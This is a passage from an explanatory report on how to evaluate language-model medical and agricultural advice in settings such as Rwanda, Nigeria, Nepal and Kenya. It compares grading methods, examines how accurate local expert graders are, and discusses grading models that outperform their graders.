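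Style can also reveal who wrote an answer. In describing their methods, Rutunda and colleagues do not mention hiding the source of each answer from the graders. Removing the names would probably not have hidden it well, because a doctor who has read a few dozen chatbot replies will recognise their headings and encouraging tone. Feng and colleagues displayed every answer in the same format, which removes some of these clues. An evaluator could also ask graders to guess the source of each answer, then check whether they still prefer the model's answers when they guess wrong.

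The GPs had two to five years' experience and the graders had at least three, so some graders may have been no more experienced than the doctors whose answers they graded. The same hospital director recruited both groups, so they may share habits and blind spots. A GP who answers 270 written questions for a fee may also take less care than one who answers a call about a sick child.

The questions were tidier than real ones too. The CHWs were trained to describe a case, and the nurses had removed about a fifth of the recordings. In practice, a CHW might forget to mention the child's age, and a doctor on the phone would ask for it. The study could not give the doctor credit for asking.

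The Rwandan result is therefore good evidence that models could already write fuller answers to well-described cases than these clinicians did, and that senior Rwandan doctors liked the answers. It is much weaker evidence that the models knew more about Rwandan practice. Rutunda and colleagues call for field studies of whether patients benefit.

### Rating scales

A five-point scale suits qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. Its scores are also easy to average, but an average can hide a dangerous answer. An answer that scored 1 on the severity of possible harm and 5 on the other ten Rwandan criteria would average 4.64, which is higher than Gemini's average. An evaluator who uses a scale should therefore also publish how many answers scored badly on harm.

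Graders use the numbers differently, so one doctor's 4 may be another's 3. Bologna and colleagues merged their five points into three because the finer distinctions added variation but no information. Scales also have a maximum, so if a 2024 model already averages 4.5 out of 5, a much better model can gain only half a point.

Rating answers takes more work than it seems to. With six answers and 11 criteria, each question needs 66 scores, so an evaluator with 262 questions had to give about 17,000. The evaluator is unlikely to have thought carefully about every one. Dropping criteria that nobody will use to make a decision could save a lot of time.

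Teams also use different scales and criteria. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed this research in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* and concluded that such differences make it hard to compare studies or combine their evidence. For example, scores of 4.5 in a study in Rwanda and 4.3 in one in Nigeria do not show which model is better.

### Yes/no rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks an answer against. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric of specific yes/no criteria. Each rubric has about ten criteria on average, and there are more than 48,000 in total.

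Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide for people who want to run the test themselves, illustrates the scoring with a woman who has diabetes and is afraid of starting insulin:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a health professional about the dose | 4 |
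| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the 22 positive points available. An answer that meets the first four criteria and avoids the two faults scores 22/22, or 100%. The same answer with a made-up fact scores 14/22, or 64%. Unlike simply averaging ratings, weighting the criteria requires physicians to decide in advance how serious each fault is.

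Graders also agree more often when the questions are precise. "Does the answer say to refer a child who cannot drink?" requires less personal judgement than "How safe is this answer?" In an experiment on metabolic health, summarised by Thenote.app, graders agreed more when they answered precise yes/no questions than when they used rating scales, and they took less than half the time.

But a rubric, like a list of golden facts, gives no credit for good advice its author didn't think of. Feng and colleagues make a similar objection.

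Rubrics can favour long answers too, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while those helped by OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48. The physicians without AI were probably writing the short replies that doctors usually write, and their score is not the percentage of answers they got right.

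HealthBench has 1,097 conversations about adapting advice to different countries and levels of resources. But its 262 physicians are spread across 60 countries, an average of just over four per country, so a local project would need to write its own criteria.

Writing rubrics takes expert time at the start, but marking answers against them is fast. Experts can save time by writing one set of criteria for each type of question instead of for every question. For example, a few Rwandan doctors could agree on what any answer about a feverish child must include, and graders could reuse that list for many of the 1,133 malaria questions, adding a criterion or two for unusual cases.

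### Choosing between two answers

Graders often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 620 questions that American physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool. The graders saw answers from two of four systems and judged which was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. They took a median of 127 seconds per pair, but only 149 of the 12,000 physicians invited completed the task.

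The main measure was the win difference:

**Win difference** = (wins − losses) ÷ all comparisons

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5, which usually gave the shorter answer, had −21.1 points. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, but researchers from outside the company did the analysis, and questions from HealthBench gave results in the same direction.

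Feng and colleagues also let graders call a pair about equal. On accuracy, physicians preferred Gemini to Claude 28.5% of the time and Claude to Gemini 26.4% of the time, so they rated the two about equal in the remaining 45%. If ties weren't allowed, as in a strict forced choice, graders would have had to pick a winner in all of those cases, perhaps based on style.

The bigger problem is that a comparison shows only which answer is better. If both answers omit an urgent referral, the better-written one wins and the evaluator doesn't learn that both are dangerous.

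A Nigerian study shows that the model experts prefer may not be the safer one. HelpMum, an organisation that runs chatbots on maternal health and vaccination, fine-tuned two versions of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, one for each subject. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) compared each with the original model on 100 questions. Two Nigerian physicians, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated the answers on five criteria, flagged serious problems and gave each model's answers a preference score. These scores are not a strict forced choice, but overall preference can still be compared directly with the other measures.

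| | Original, maternal health | Fine-tuned, maternal health | Original, vaccination | Fine-tuned, vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 4.11 | 4.47 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Safety rating | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| Safety concerns flagged | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| All serious problems flagged | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

In maternal health, the fine-tuned model did better on every measure, and the physicians preferred it in 78% of cases. In vaccination, the fine-tuned model received five times as many safety flags as the original, yet the two models' preference scores were practically the same. Many of the flags concerned advice on keeping vaccines cold. An evaluator who had asked only for preferences would have rated the vaccination models equal and missed the safety problem. Ajibade and colleagues suggest that language style or apparent empathy may have affected the physicians' preferences.

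Both physicians worked for HelpMum and were co-authors of the study. They did not know which answers came from their employer's models, so they could not easily favour them, and they did mark the vaccination model down. They also agreed closely, but colleagues may share standards, and a different pair might agree less. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), for example, the author and one clinician gave the same verdict on 47 of 50 answers, while that clinician and a second one agreed only moderately.

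Comparisons are therefore most useful when a team has already checked that two models are safe and wants to know which one its doctors or extension workers would rather use.

### Marking errors

Graders can also label what is wrong with an answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) did this in Nepal. More than 9,000 people, about a fifth of them community health volunteers, asked questions of a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Four experts labelled the answers to over 14,000 queries. They recorded whether each answer was accurate, whether it was in the right language, and whether it had any of eight other faults, such as being incomplete, outdated, unsafe or culturally inappropriate. For example, an answer that recommended a contraceptive not sold in Nepal counted as culturally inappropriate.

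The experts judged 62.1% of GPT-3.5's answers accurate, but only 35.1% both accurate and free of other faults. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Still, a test of accuracy alone would have missed the faults in the 27% of answers that were accurate but flawed in other ways.

Developers can also use the labels to see what to fix, which they can't learn from an average score of 4.2. Incomplete answers were by far the most common problem, partly because the researchers had limited the length of the replies and 65% stopped mid-sentence. A developer who saw only a low overall score might have blamed the model's medical knowledge.

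Experts can mark the errors in a good answer quickly, but a bad one takes longer. The total workload can still be overwhelming. The Nepali experts had to assess more than 30,000 responses against 11 criteria, and Sharma and colleagues report that this took more time and resources than they expected. The experts could not routinely review one another's work, and some labels were missing.

A missing label is also ambiguous. The experts labelled most kinds of problem only when they noticed one, so a missing safety label could mean that the answer was safe or that a tired grader had not thought about safety. Requiring graders to tick "none found" for the most serious faults would separate the two cases with little extra work.

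Graders find it harder to notice omissions than false statements. In Bologna and colleagues' experiment, physicians agreed well on whether a sentence was correct but poorly on whether an answer communicated the risks, because the second judgment required them to think of what the answer should have included. A short checklist of warnings for each type of question would probably help.

Grading every sentence is slow. Physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study took almost eight minutes to grade six sentences, compared with four minutes for a whole answer. Grading three randomly chosen sentences gave similar scores in about half the time. Sampling sentences is a sensible way to estimate a model's average correctness, but not to approve an individual answer for use, because the grader may have skipped a dangerous sentence.

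### Estimating harm

Two answers with one error each can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. McKinney and colleagues describe a hospital project in which physicians reviewed AI-written discharge summaries and recorded the type of error, how severe the harm could be and how likely that harm was. The Rwandan graders also scored severity and likelihood, but on the same five-point scale they used for clarity.

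A number is more informative than a point on a scale. A grader could answer, "If 100 CHWs followed this advice for patients like this one, how many patients would be seriously harmed?" On a scale, two doctors might both choose "unlikely" when one means one patient in 100 and the other means 15.

Experts should rate the severity of harm separately from its likelihood. Suppose one reply would send 20 families in 100 on an unnecessary trip to a clinic, and another would delay referrals and lead to one death in 100. The first is more likely to cause harm, but almost everyone would consider the second worse. A single "risk of harm" score could rank the first as worse.

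These estimates are the hardest judgements to make. Doctors rarely find out what would have happened to a patient who got different advice, so they get little practice at estimating it, and their figures for rare events can be far off. The estimate also depends on what the CHW does with the advice, since an experienced CHW may ignore a bad dose that a new one would follow. It therefore makes sense to ask for a number only when a grader has already said an answer could cause serious harm, and to ask for a range as well as a best guess.

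### Scoring alone, discussing, and scoring alone again

Two doctors who disagree may have different information. For instance, only one may know that the road to the clinic is flooded. Letting them talk would improve both scores, but it can also make the quieter or more junior doctor defer. Structured elicitation is a family of methods for getting the benefits of discussion with less pressure to defer.

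The oldest well-known version is the Delphi method, from the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. In the classic form, they never meet. McKinney and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly use Delphi to write rubrics.

The IDEA protocol adds a real discussion. Its name stands for its four steps:

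1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately records a judgement. If the judgement is a number, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's judgements, usually without names. The experts compare their evidence and sort out any differences in how they read the question. They do not have to agree.
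3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately records a second judgement, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second judgements, typically by averaging them.

The Rwandan procedure also began with private scores, but the evaluators then had to discuss them and bring them within one point of each other or drop the question. Suppose one doctor gives an answer 2 for likelihood of harm because of the flooded road, and the other, who does not know about the flood, gives it 5. Under the Rwandan rule, they could settle on 3 and 4, although neither has a good reason for the new score. Under IDEA, the first doctor would explain about the road, and the second might privately change the 5 to a 2, making the average 2. If the second doctor had a good reason to stay at 5, the disagreement would remain on record.

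Rutunda and colleagues describe the final Rwandan scores as independent, but discussion had already brought some of them closer together. Only the scores from before the meeting can show how much the doctors agreed independently. The 18 questions the researchers removed were too few to change the averages much, but they may have been among the most useful to study, because trained local doctors could not agree on what good advice for them was.

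Running all four steps for every answer would take too much of the doctors' time. A project could reserve the full process for answers whose private scores differ widely or that any grader considers dangerous. The doctors would not need to travel, because a coordinator could send the anonymized scores and reasons to a phone group, let the doctors discuss them for a day, and collect the second scores by private message.

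### A form for one answer

A grading form can combine the cheaper parts of these methods. Suppose the CHW from earlier asks about a two-year-old with watery diarrhoea during the rains. The model advises giving oral rehydration solution in small sips, continuing to feed the child, sending a stool sample to the laboratory, and referring the child if there is no improvement after three days. The last column uses invented figures to show how graders might complete the form.

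| Part | Question | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | Is any statement medically wrong? | No / Yes (underline it) / Don't know | No |
| Technical correctness | Is anything essential missing? | No / Yes (write it) / Don't know | Yes: refer at once if the child is unusually drowsy or cannot drink |
| Local feasibility | Could a CHW here carry out every step today? | Yes / No (give the step and reason) / Don't know | No: the laboratory is across a flooded road |
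| Danger | Could following only this advice lead to serious harm? | No / Yes (say how) / Don't know | Yes: the family may wait too long |
| Danger | If so, in how many of 100 similar cases? | Lowest, highest and best guess | 1, 10, 3 |
| Decision | What should happen to this reply? | Send / Correct first / Do not send | Correct first |

A doctor or nurse can answer the questions about correctness and danger. A community health worker or nurse who works in the area should answer the feasibility question, even if a more senior doctor is available. To reduce anchoring, the clinician should write down the main advice they would give before reading the model's reply. Grading a good reply then takes only four ticks and a decision.

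Without the "don't know" option, a doctor who has never worked in the district will probably guess that the laboratory is reachable, and the guess will look like knowledge in the results.

The evaluator should report each part of the grade separately, for example as the share of replies with a medical error, the share with a step that a CHW could not carry out, and the share that could cause serious harm. In a combined score, good writing and medical accuracy could offset a missing referral. Separate results also make the work easier to reuse in another district, where graders would mainly need to redo the parts on feasibility and danger.

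## How accurate the local experts are

Evaluators usually choose local experts by job title and years of experience, then treat their answers or grades as correct. Researchers have tested people in these jobs by asking what they would do for an invented patient, sending them actors with rehearsed symptoms, and comparing their diagnoses with laboratory results. The experts often did worse than their titles would suggest, although their accuracy depended a lot on the kind of question.

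### What practitioners know and what they do

A vignette is an invented case that researchers use to test what a practitioner knows. For the vignettes in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, two researchers visited each provider. One played the patient and answered any questions, while the other gave instructions and recorded the conversation. The providers knew the patient was not real.

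A standardised patient is an actor who visits a clinic, pretends to have a set illness, and follows a memorised script. The practitioner takes the actor for a real patient, so the visit shows how the practitioner normally treats patients. The know-do gap is the difference between what practitioners say they would do and what they do.

*The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* used both methods for angina and diabetes in rural China, and it explains why the gap is worth measuring. Practitioners who fail the vignette may need training, but those who pass it and then treat the actor badly already know what to do, so the cause is probably something else, such as poor incentives.

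The gap between what providers know and what they do can be very large. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes studies in Delhi and China in which actors posing as patients visited providers. Some weeks later, researchers gave the same providers a vignette with the same symptoms and script. In Delhi, the use of chest X-rays or sputum tests was 62 percentage points higher in the vignettes than with the actors, and in China it was 47 points higher. At least 62% of the Delhi providers must therefore have known what to do. The providers also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they said they would in the vignettes.

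*Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* found a similar pattern for childhood pneumonia and diarrhoea among health extension workers in Ethiopia. About 76% knew that a cough or fast breathing is a sign of pneumonia, but only 47% asked about it. For diarrhoea, 84% knew to ask whether the child had it, but only 41% asked. Only 36% had a good knowledge of the signs of pneumonia.

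Two checks, however, were done more often than they were mentioned. Only 32% mentioned checking for blood in the stool, but 43% did it. For restlessness or irritability in the child, the figures were 32% and 38%. Both differences could be due to chance, but people may also forget to mention routine steps when an interviewer asks.

An expert who writes a reference answer or grades a chatbot is in much the same position as a provider answering a vignette. This is mostly an advantage, because an evaluator wants the doctor's knowledge that a patient needs a sputum test, even if the doctor would skip the test when busy. But it also means that written answers, like those the Rwandan clinicians gave, may be better than the care the same people provide in person.

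The gap also limits what good advice can achieve. If a provider already knows to order a sputum test but doesn't, a chatbot's recommendation to order one may change nothing.

Graders therefore need precise questions. Asking "Is this what a nurse here would do?" may lead them to approve common bad habits. They can use their knowledge to answer "Is this what a nurse here should do?" and their experience of local conditions to answer "Could a nurse here do this?"

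### Recognising cassava disease

In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) tested extension officers, researchers and farmers alongside a phone app that diagnoses cassava problems from pictures of leaves. Unusually, they first checked their own experts. Two cassava specialists inspected 75 plants for signs of two viral diseases, and a laboratory then tested the leaves for the viruses.

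The specialists correctly diagnosed 95% of the plants for cassava mosaic disease and 81% for cassava brown streak disease. They missed brown streak in 9 of the 44 plants that carried the virus. Most of the missed infections produced few or no symptoms, so more experience would not have helped much.

Ten specialists then agreed on a diagnosis for each of 170 photographs of leaves, which showed the two diseases, damage from green mites and a few other conditions. Sixty people looked at each photograph for 15 seconds and wrote down what they saw. The table shows the average scores for groups of ten.

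| Group | Trained in cassava pests and diseases | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86% | 21% |
| Extension officers | 49% | 32% |
| Farmers | 23% | 12% |

The extension officers' scores are even worse than they look, because brown streak appeared in 69 of the 170 photographs and someone who wrote "brown streak" every time would have scored 41%. The trained officers beat this by only eight percentage points, and the untrained officers scored below it.

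Training in the specific subject mattered much more than the job title. The untrained researchers worked at the same institute as the trained ones but scored lower than untrained extension officers. In Busia County in western Kenya, a course for 30 extension officers raised their average from 35% to 50%, still far below the specialists. An evaluator who needs graders for pictures of sick cassava should therefore test all candidates on pictures with known diagnoses, whatever their job.

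The test was somewhat unfair to the officers. The trained researchers came from the institute whose specialists had written the answer key, so they may have learned the same habits. A single photograph also shows less than the plant itself. The specialists recognised brown streak in only 74% of photographs of leaves from plants they had diagnosed with it in the field, because some leaves on a diseased plant look healthy. Officers would probably also do better in a field, where they can look at the whole plant.

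The app averaged 40% in its 2018 version and 65% in its 2020 version, which was better than the trained officers. The app is now old, but its results show that a fairly simple program could already outperform the people who might have graded it.

### Rice advice in Kano State

A leaf with mosaic disease looks much the same in Tanzania and Kenya, but a small study in northern Nigeria suggests that extension workers do better on questions about their own district.

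In *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers' questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024) collected questions that 107 rice farmers in Kano State wanted to ask an extension agent, and combined them into 32. Six agents wrote answers, three with extension materials to consult and three without. ChatGPT answered the same questions in August 2023. Four local rice experts then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for quality and local relevance, without knowing their source.

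ChatGPT's answers scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.3 for agents with materials and 3.2 for agents without them. These scores are now out of date, and they partly reflect the length of the answers. ChatGPT's answers averaged 335 words and the agents' averaged ten, so raters could probably tell them apart even with the names hidden.

The agents' short answers were right in three cases where ChatGPT was wrong. For transplanted rice, ChatGPT recommended 80 to 120 kg of seed per hectare, while an agent wrote 35 to 40 kg. For rice sown directly in the dry season, ChatGPT recommended planting in November or December, while an agent gave the third week of January to the second week of February. ChatGPT also described government schemes that help farmers buy chemicals, but no such schemes existed.

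The evaluators noticed some of this but did not penalise it heavily. They gave the seed answer 2.5, halfway between "poor" and "acceptable", although a farmer who followed it would have bought at least twice as much seed as they needed. The false answer about financial help scored 2.8, as did the agents who had answered without materials.

All six agents read ChatGPT's answers and rated them better than their own. They were judging the whole set, and ChatGPT gave more detail on most subjects. Still, people who knew the local seed rate preferred a set of answers that got it badly wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that farmers should not yet use ChatGPT directly, and suggested that it draft replies for agents to correct. Agents can only correct a draft if they check each figure, and their overall ratings don't show that they do.

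The study had no field trial or independent laboratory to confirm the right seed rate or planting date. The errors the experts reported are still credible because they concern matters that local research organisations and extension agencies deal with every season.

### Examining patients or reading their notes

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of judging the same medical advice. The trial included 660 patients who visited two private clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025. Community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw the patients first. These workers are often the main providers in understaffed public clinics, but they said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor.

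The trial had six steps:

1. A health worker questioned the patient and wrote a care plan, but did not give any treatment.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. An on-site physician examined and treated the same patient independently.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician graded the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.
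6. For 59 patients, academic physicians also graded both plans, using only the written notes and test results.

In response to the feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

The on-site physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in about 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 points from about 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from about 41%. Diagnoses did not improve, and tests the physicians considered useless rose from about eight to ten per 100 patients. These results come from 450 of the later patients, because a software error had put the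 original plan first in every pair until late February.

Abaluck and colleagues also measured harm in a better way than with an ordinary five-point scale. The physicians estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan, using reference points worked out in advance. For example, an unnecessary antibiotic for a child counted as a loss of 5 hours, and failing to treat a child's uncomplicated malaria counted as a loss of 11 weeks. The average loss did not change significantly either.

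Dislike of AI does not seem to explain the result. Physicians who guessed which plan was the revised one were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably if they thought a model had helped with it. Taking their guesses into account made little difference to the result.

The academic physicians reached a more favourable conclusion. They worked at a university and a teaching hospital in Kano and had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. The table shows, in percentage points, how the feedback changed each group's verdicts on the same 59 patients.

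| Verdict | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 (not significant) |
| Plan risks long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 (not significant) |
| Plan is the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 (not significant) |

The groups differed less clearly than the first row suggests. Two academics but only one on-site physician graded each patient's plans, so the physicians' result is less precise. It is compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 6-point rise. The two groups' results on long-term harm were close. The last row is stronger evidence of real disagreement, because the academics clearly preferred the revised plans, while the on-site physicians, if anything, preferred the originals.

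The researchers picked 59 patients whose on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the sample was not typical. The comparison shows how two groups of doctors judge difficult cases, but not how much the feedback helped patients in general.

### Why the doctors disagreed

Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases and found that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seemed to account for the difference. The model's feedback led health workers to do more about blood pressure, and the academics valued this more than the on-site physicians did.

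They offer two explanations. The academics had more training, so they may have understood the future risks better. Alternatively, the on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have had good reason to think that treating the blood pressure more aggressively would not work, would not solve the problem the patient came with, or was not what the patient wanted.

One published piece of feedback shows how both views could be reasonable. A woman with a painful leg joint had a high blood pressure of 163/107, and the health worker planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it further. The model's advice was to measure again and, if the reading stayed high, to start or adjust blood pressure treatment before giving the naproxen. A family medicine specialist would see a chance to prevent a stroke, while a physician in the clinic might see a patient who wants relief for her leg and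 will probably not return for the months of follow-up that blood pressure treatment needs.

The research team's instructions to the model somewhat support the second explanation. The team told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition, and that return visits were rare. The on-site physicians may have been applying the same standard.

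If so, the two groups disagreed partly about what the clinic is for, and more medical knowledge would not settle that. Before grading starts, an evaluator has to decide whether good advice means solving today's complaint or also reducing the risk of a stroke in ten years, and tell the graders. Whether the physicians' pessimism about treatment is justified is a factual question, though, and researchers could test it by finding out how many patients kept taking their tablets.

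Both groups practised in Kano, so this was not a comparison of local experts with outsiders. They differed in training and in what they could observe, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A follow-up could do so by having academics examine half of the patients and read the notes of the rest.

### Checking the physicians against laboratory tests

The laboratory results are a reason for caution about trusting the on-site physicians' judgment, even though the physicians examined the patients. The table shows how many patients with a positive result would have been tested under each plan.

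| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Health worker, original plan | Health worker, revised plan | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The physicians requested a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 3 of the 15 with a urinary infection. The health workers were no better before the feedback and hardly better after it. They caught more malaria than the physicians, but only by ordering tests for more than half of all patients. They would have tested 300 of the 560 patients without malaria, while the physicians tested 129.

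Some of the missed cases may not have mattered much. Mild anaemia is common, urine tests can give false positives, and a doctor can sometimes treat from symptoms alone. But an evaluator who used the physicians' decisions as ground truth would have marked a model wrong for recommending most of the tests that came back positive.

The laboratory results do not show that the academics were right either. The academics had the results when they graded, so nobody knows how many cases they would have missed without them. No laboratory test can determine whether the woman's blood pressure was worth treating. The tests are a good check on decisions about the three conditions they cover, but they cannot verify either group's opinions on anything else.

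### Following patients in Nairobi

Measuring what happens to patients avoids some of these problems. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has done this for a tool called AI Consult, which runs a language model on a clinician's notes during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. When the signal is red, the clinician must read a warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

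*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. But two physicians who read the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

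In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was a stronger test. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those by clinicians who had the tool as better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

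Patients did about equally well in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's news release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), gave the experts' favourable verdict.

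These results don't show that the physicians graded the notes wrongly. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. The researchers also planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

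In Kano and Nairobi, physicians who read records saw clear improvements, but people with other evidence saw little or none. These results show that better notes don't necessarily mean better health. The most likely cause in both places is that a model that comments on written notes helps people write better notes. Some of that improvement will reflect better decisions, but someone reading the notes can't easily tell how much.

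Another result from the trial is hard to interpret from the record alone. The Kenyan panel considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of those visits. The panel judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. The clinicians may have been careless, or they may have known something they did not write down, such as that the patient had already refused a test.

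Even outcomes depend partly on expert judgement. Members of the same panel decided which events counted as treatment failures, though without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Deciding whether a patient came back with the same illness takes less judgement than deciding whether a treatment plan was appropriate, so there is less room for error.

### Judging from a recording

A grader learns more from a recording of a visit than from notes, which contain only what the health worker noticed and chose to write down. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record 800 ordinary CHW visits in two districts of Rwanda, transcribe and translate the recordings, and have a language model decide from each transcript whether to refer the patient. The CHWs would treat patients as usual and never see the model's output.

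Panels of three general practitioners judge each referral twice, first from the transcript alone and then with information on how the patient was after 5 or 14 days, along with any report from the health centre.

A panel can see from a transcript what the CHW failed to ask, such as whether a feverish child can drink, while a written note might record only "fever, two days". But a transcript doesn't show a rash, a child's laboured breathing or a mother's worried expression, and the translation software it passes through can introduce errors. The panel therefore knows more about the conversation than the academics in Kano did, but less about the patient than the on-site physicians did.

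Having the panel judge each case twice, first from the transcript alone and then with follow-up information, is useful and takes little extra work. If the panel rarely changes its judgements, an evaluator can have more confidence in judgements from transcripts alone, but if it often changes them, the first judgements are a poor ground truth.

The second judgement has its own weakness, which is hindsight. If a CHW keeps a child with a dangerous fever at home and the child recovers, the panel may approve of a bad decision because it turned out well. The transcript-only verdict better shows whether the decision was sensible at the time, while the follow-up better shows whether the panel understood the illness. It makes sense to publish both, as Menon and colleagues planned.

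### Where local experts have authority

People become accurate when they see the results of their judgements quickly and often. An extension agent who recommends a seed variety that no shop stocks will hear about it within days. A nurse finds out every week which medicines have run out, which roads are impassable and which instructions families misunderstand. On such matters, a local expert should usually overrule a model or a more qualified doctor from elsewhere. The Kano agents' answers on seed, planting dates and financial help show the kind of knowledge to expect from local experts.

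Local experts' judgment should carry much less weight on things they can't see or never hear about again. The cassava specialists could not see a virus that caused no symptoms. The physicians in Kano rarely tested for anaemia, so they rarely found it and could not learn how common it was. Similarly, for long-term risks, clinicians whose patients seldom return will not learn which of them later had strokes. For these questions, a laboratory test, a field trial or a well-supported guideline should take precedence.

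Predictions about people's behaviour fall in between. A physician who thinks that patients won't keep taking blood pressure tablets may be drawing on years of experience, or may have given up after a few discouraging cases. Graders should therefore give a reason when they call advice unrealistic. It is easy to confirm that a clinic has no tablets, but "people here won't take them" is a reasonable guess that someone should check before adding it to an answer key.

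### When the model is more accurate than the grader

Current models are much better than those in most of these studies, so experts will increasingly grade answers that are more accurate than their own, which changes how their grades should be interpreted.

If an evaluator had used a typical trained extension officer's diagnoses of the 170 cassava photographs as the answer key, a model that identified every leaf correctly would have scored only 49%, because the officer was right only that often. A worse model that made the same mistakes as the officer, such as confusing mite damage with brown streak, would have scored higher.

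The problem also arises when graders mark answers right or wrong. Suppose a grader's verdict is correct 80% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. If a is the share of the model's answers that are really right, then:

**Share marked right** = 0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a)

The table shows the results for three imaginary models.

| Answers really right | Answers marked right | "Wrong" marks that are mistaken |
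|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 85% | 71% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% | 83% |

The grader still ranks the models correctly, but the best two now appear only six points apart instead of ten, so the evaluator needs more questions to tell them apart. The last column matters more, because it shows that most of the errors the grader reports for the weakest model are real, while about five in six of those it reports for the strongest are the grader's own mistakes. A developer who changed the strongest model to remove every reported error would make it worse.

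An evaluator who knows how often the grader is right can calculate the true share of right answers from the grader's marks. If a grader who is right 80% of the time marks 77% of answers right, the true share is (0.77 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or 95%. To measure the grader's accuracy, the evaluator needs a set of answers that a test or guideline has already shown to be right or wrong. A small error in that measurement changes the result. If the evaluator wrongly believes the grader is right 85% of the time, the calculated share falls to 89%.

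The calculation also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at random. Real graders are probably more likely to accept a wrong answer if it is fluent, detailed and confident, as the ratings of ChatGPT's rice advice suggest. These mistakes can reverse a ranking, and adding more questions doesn't help.

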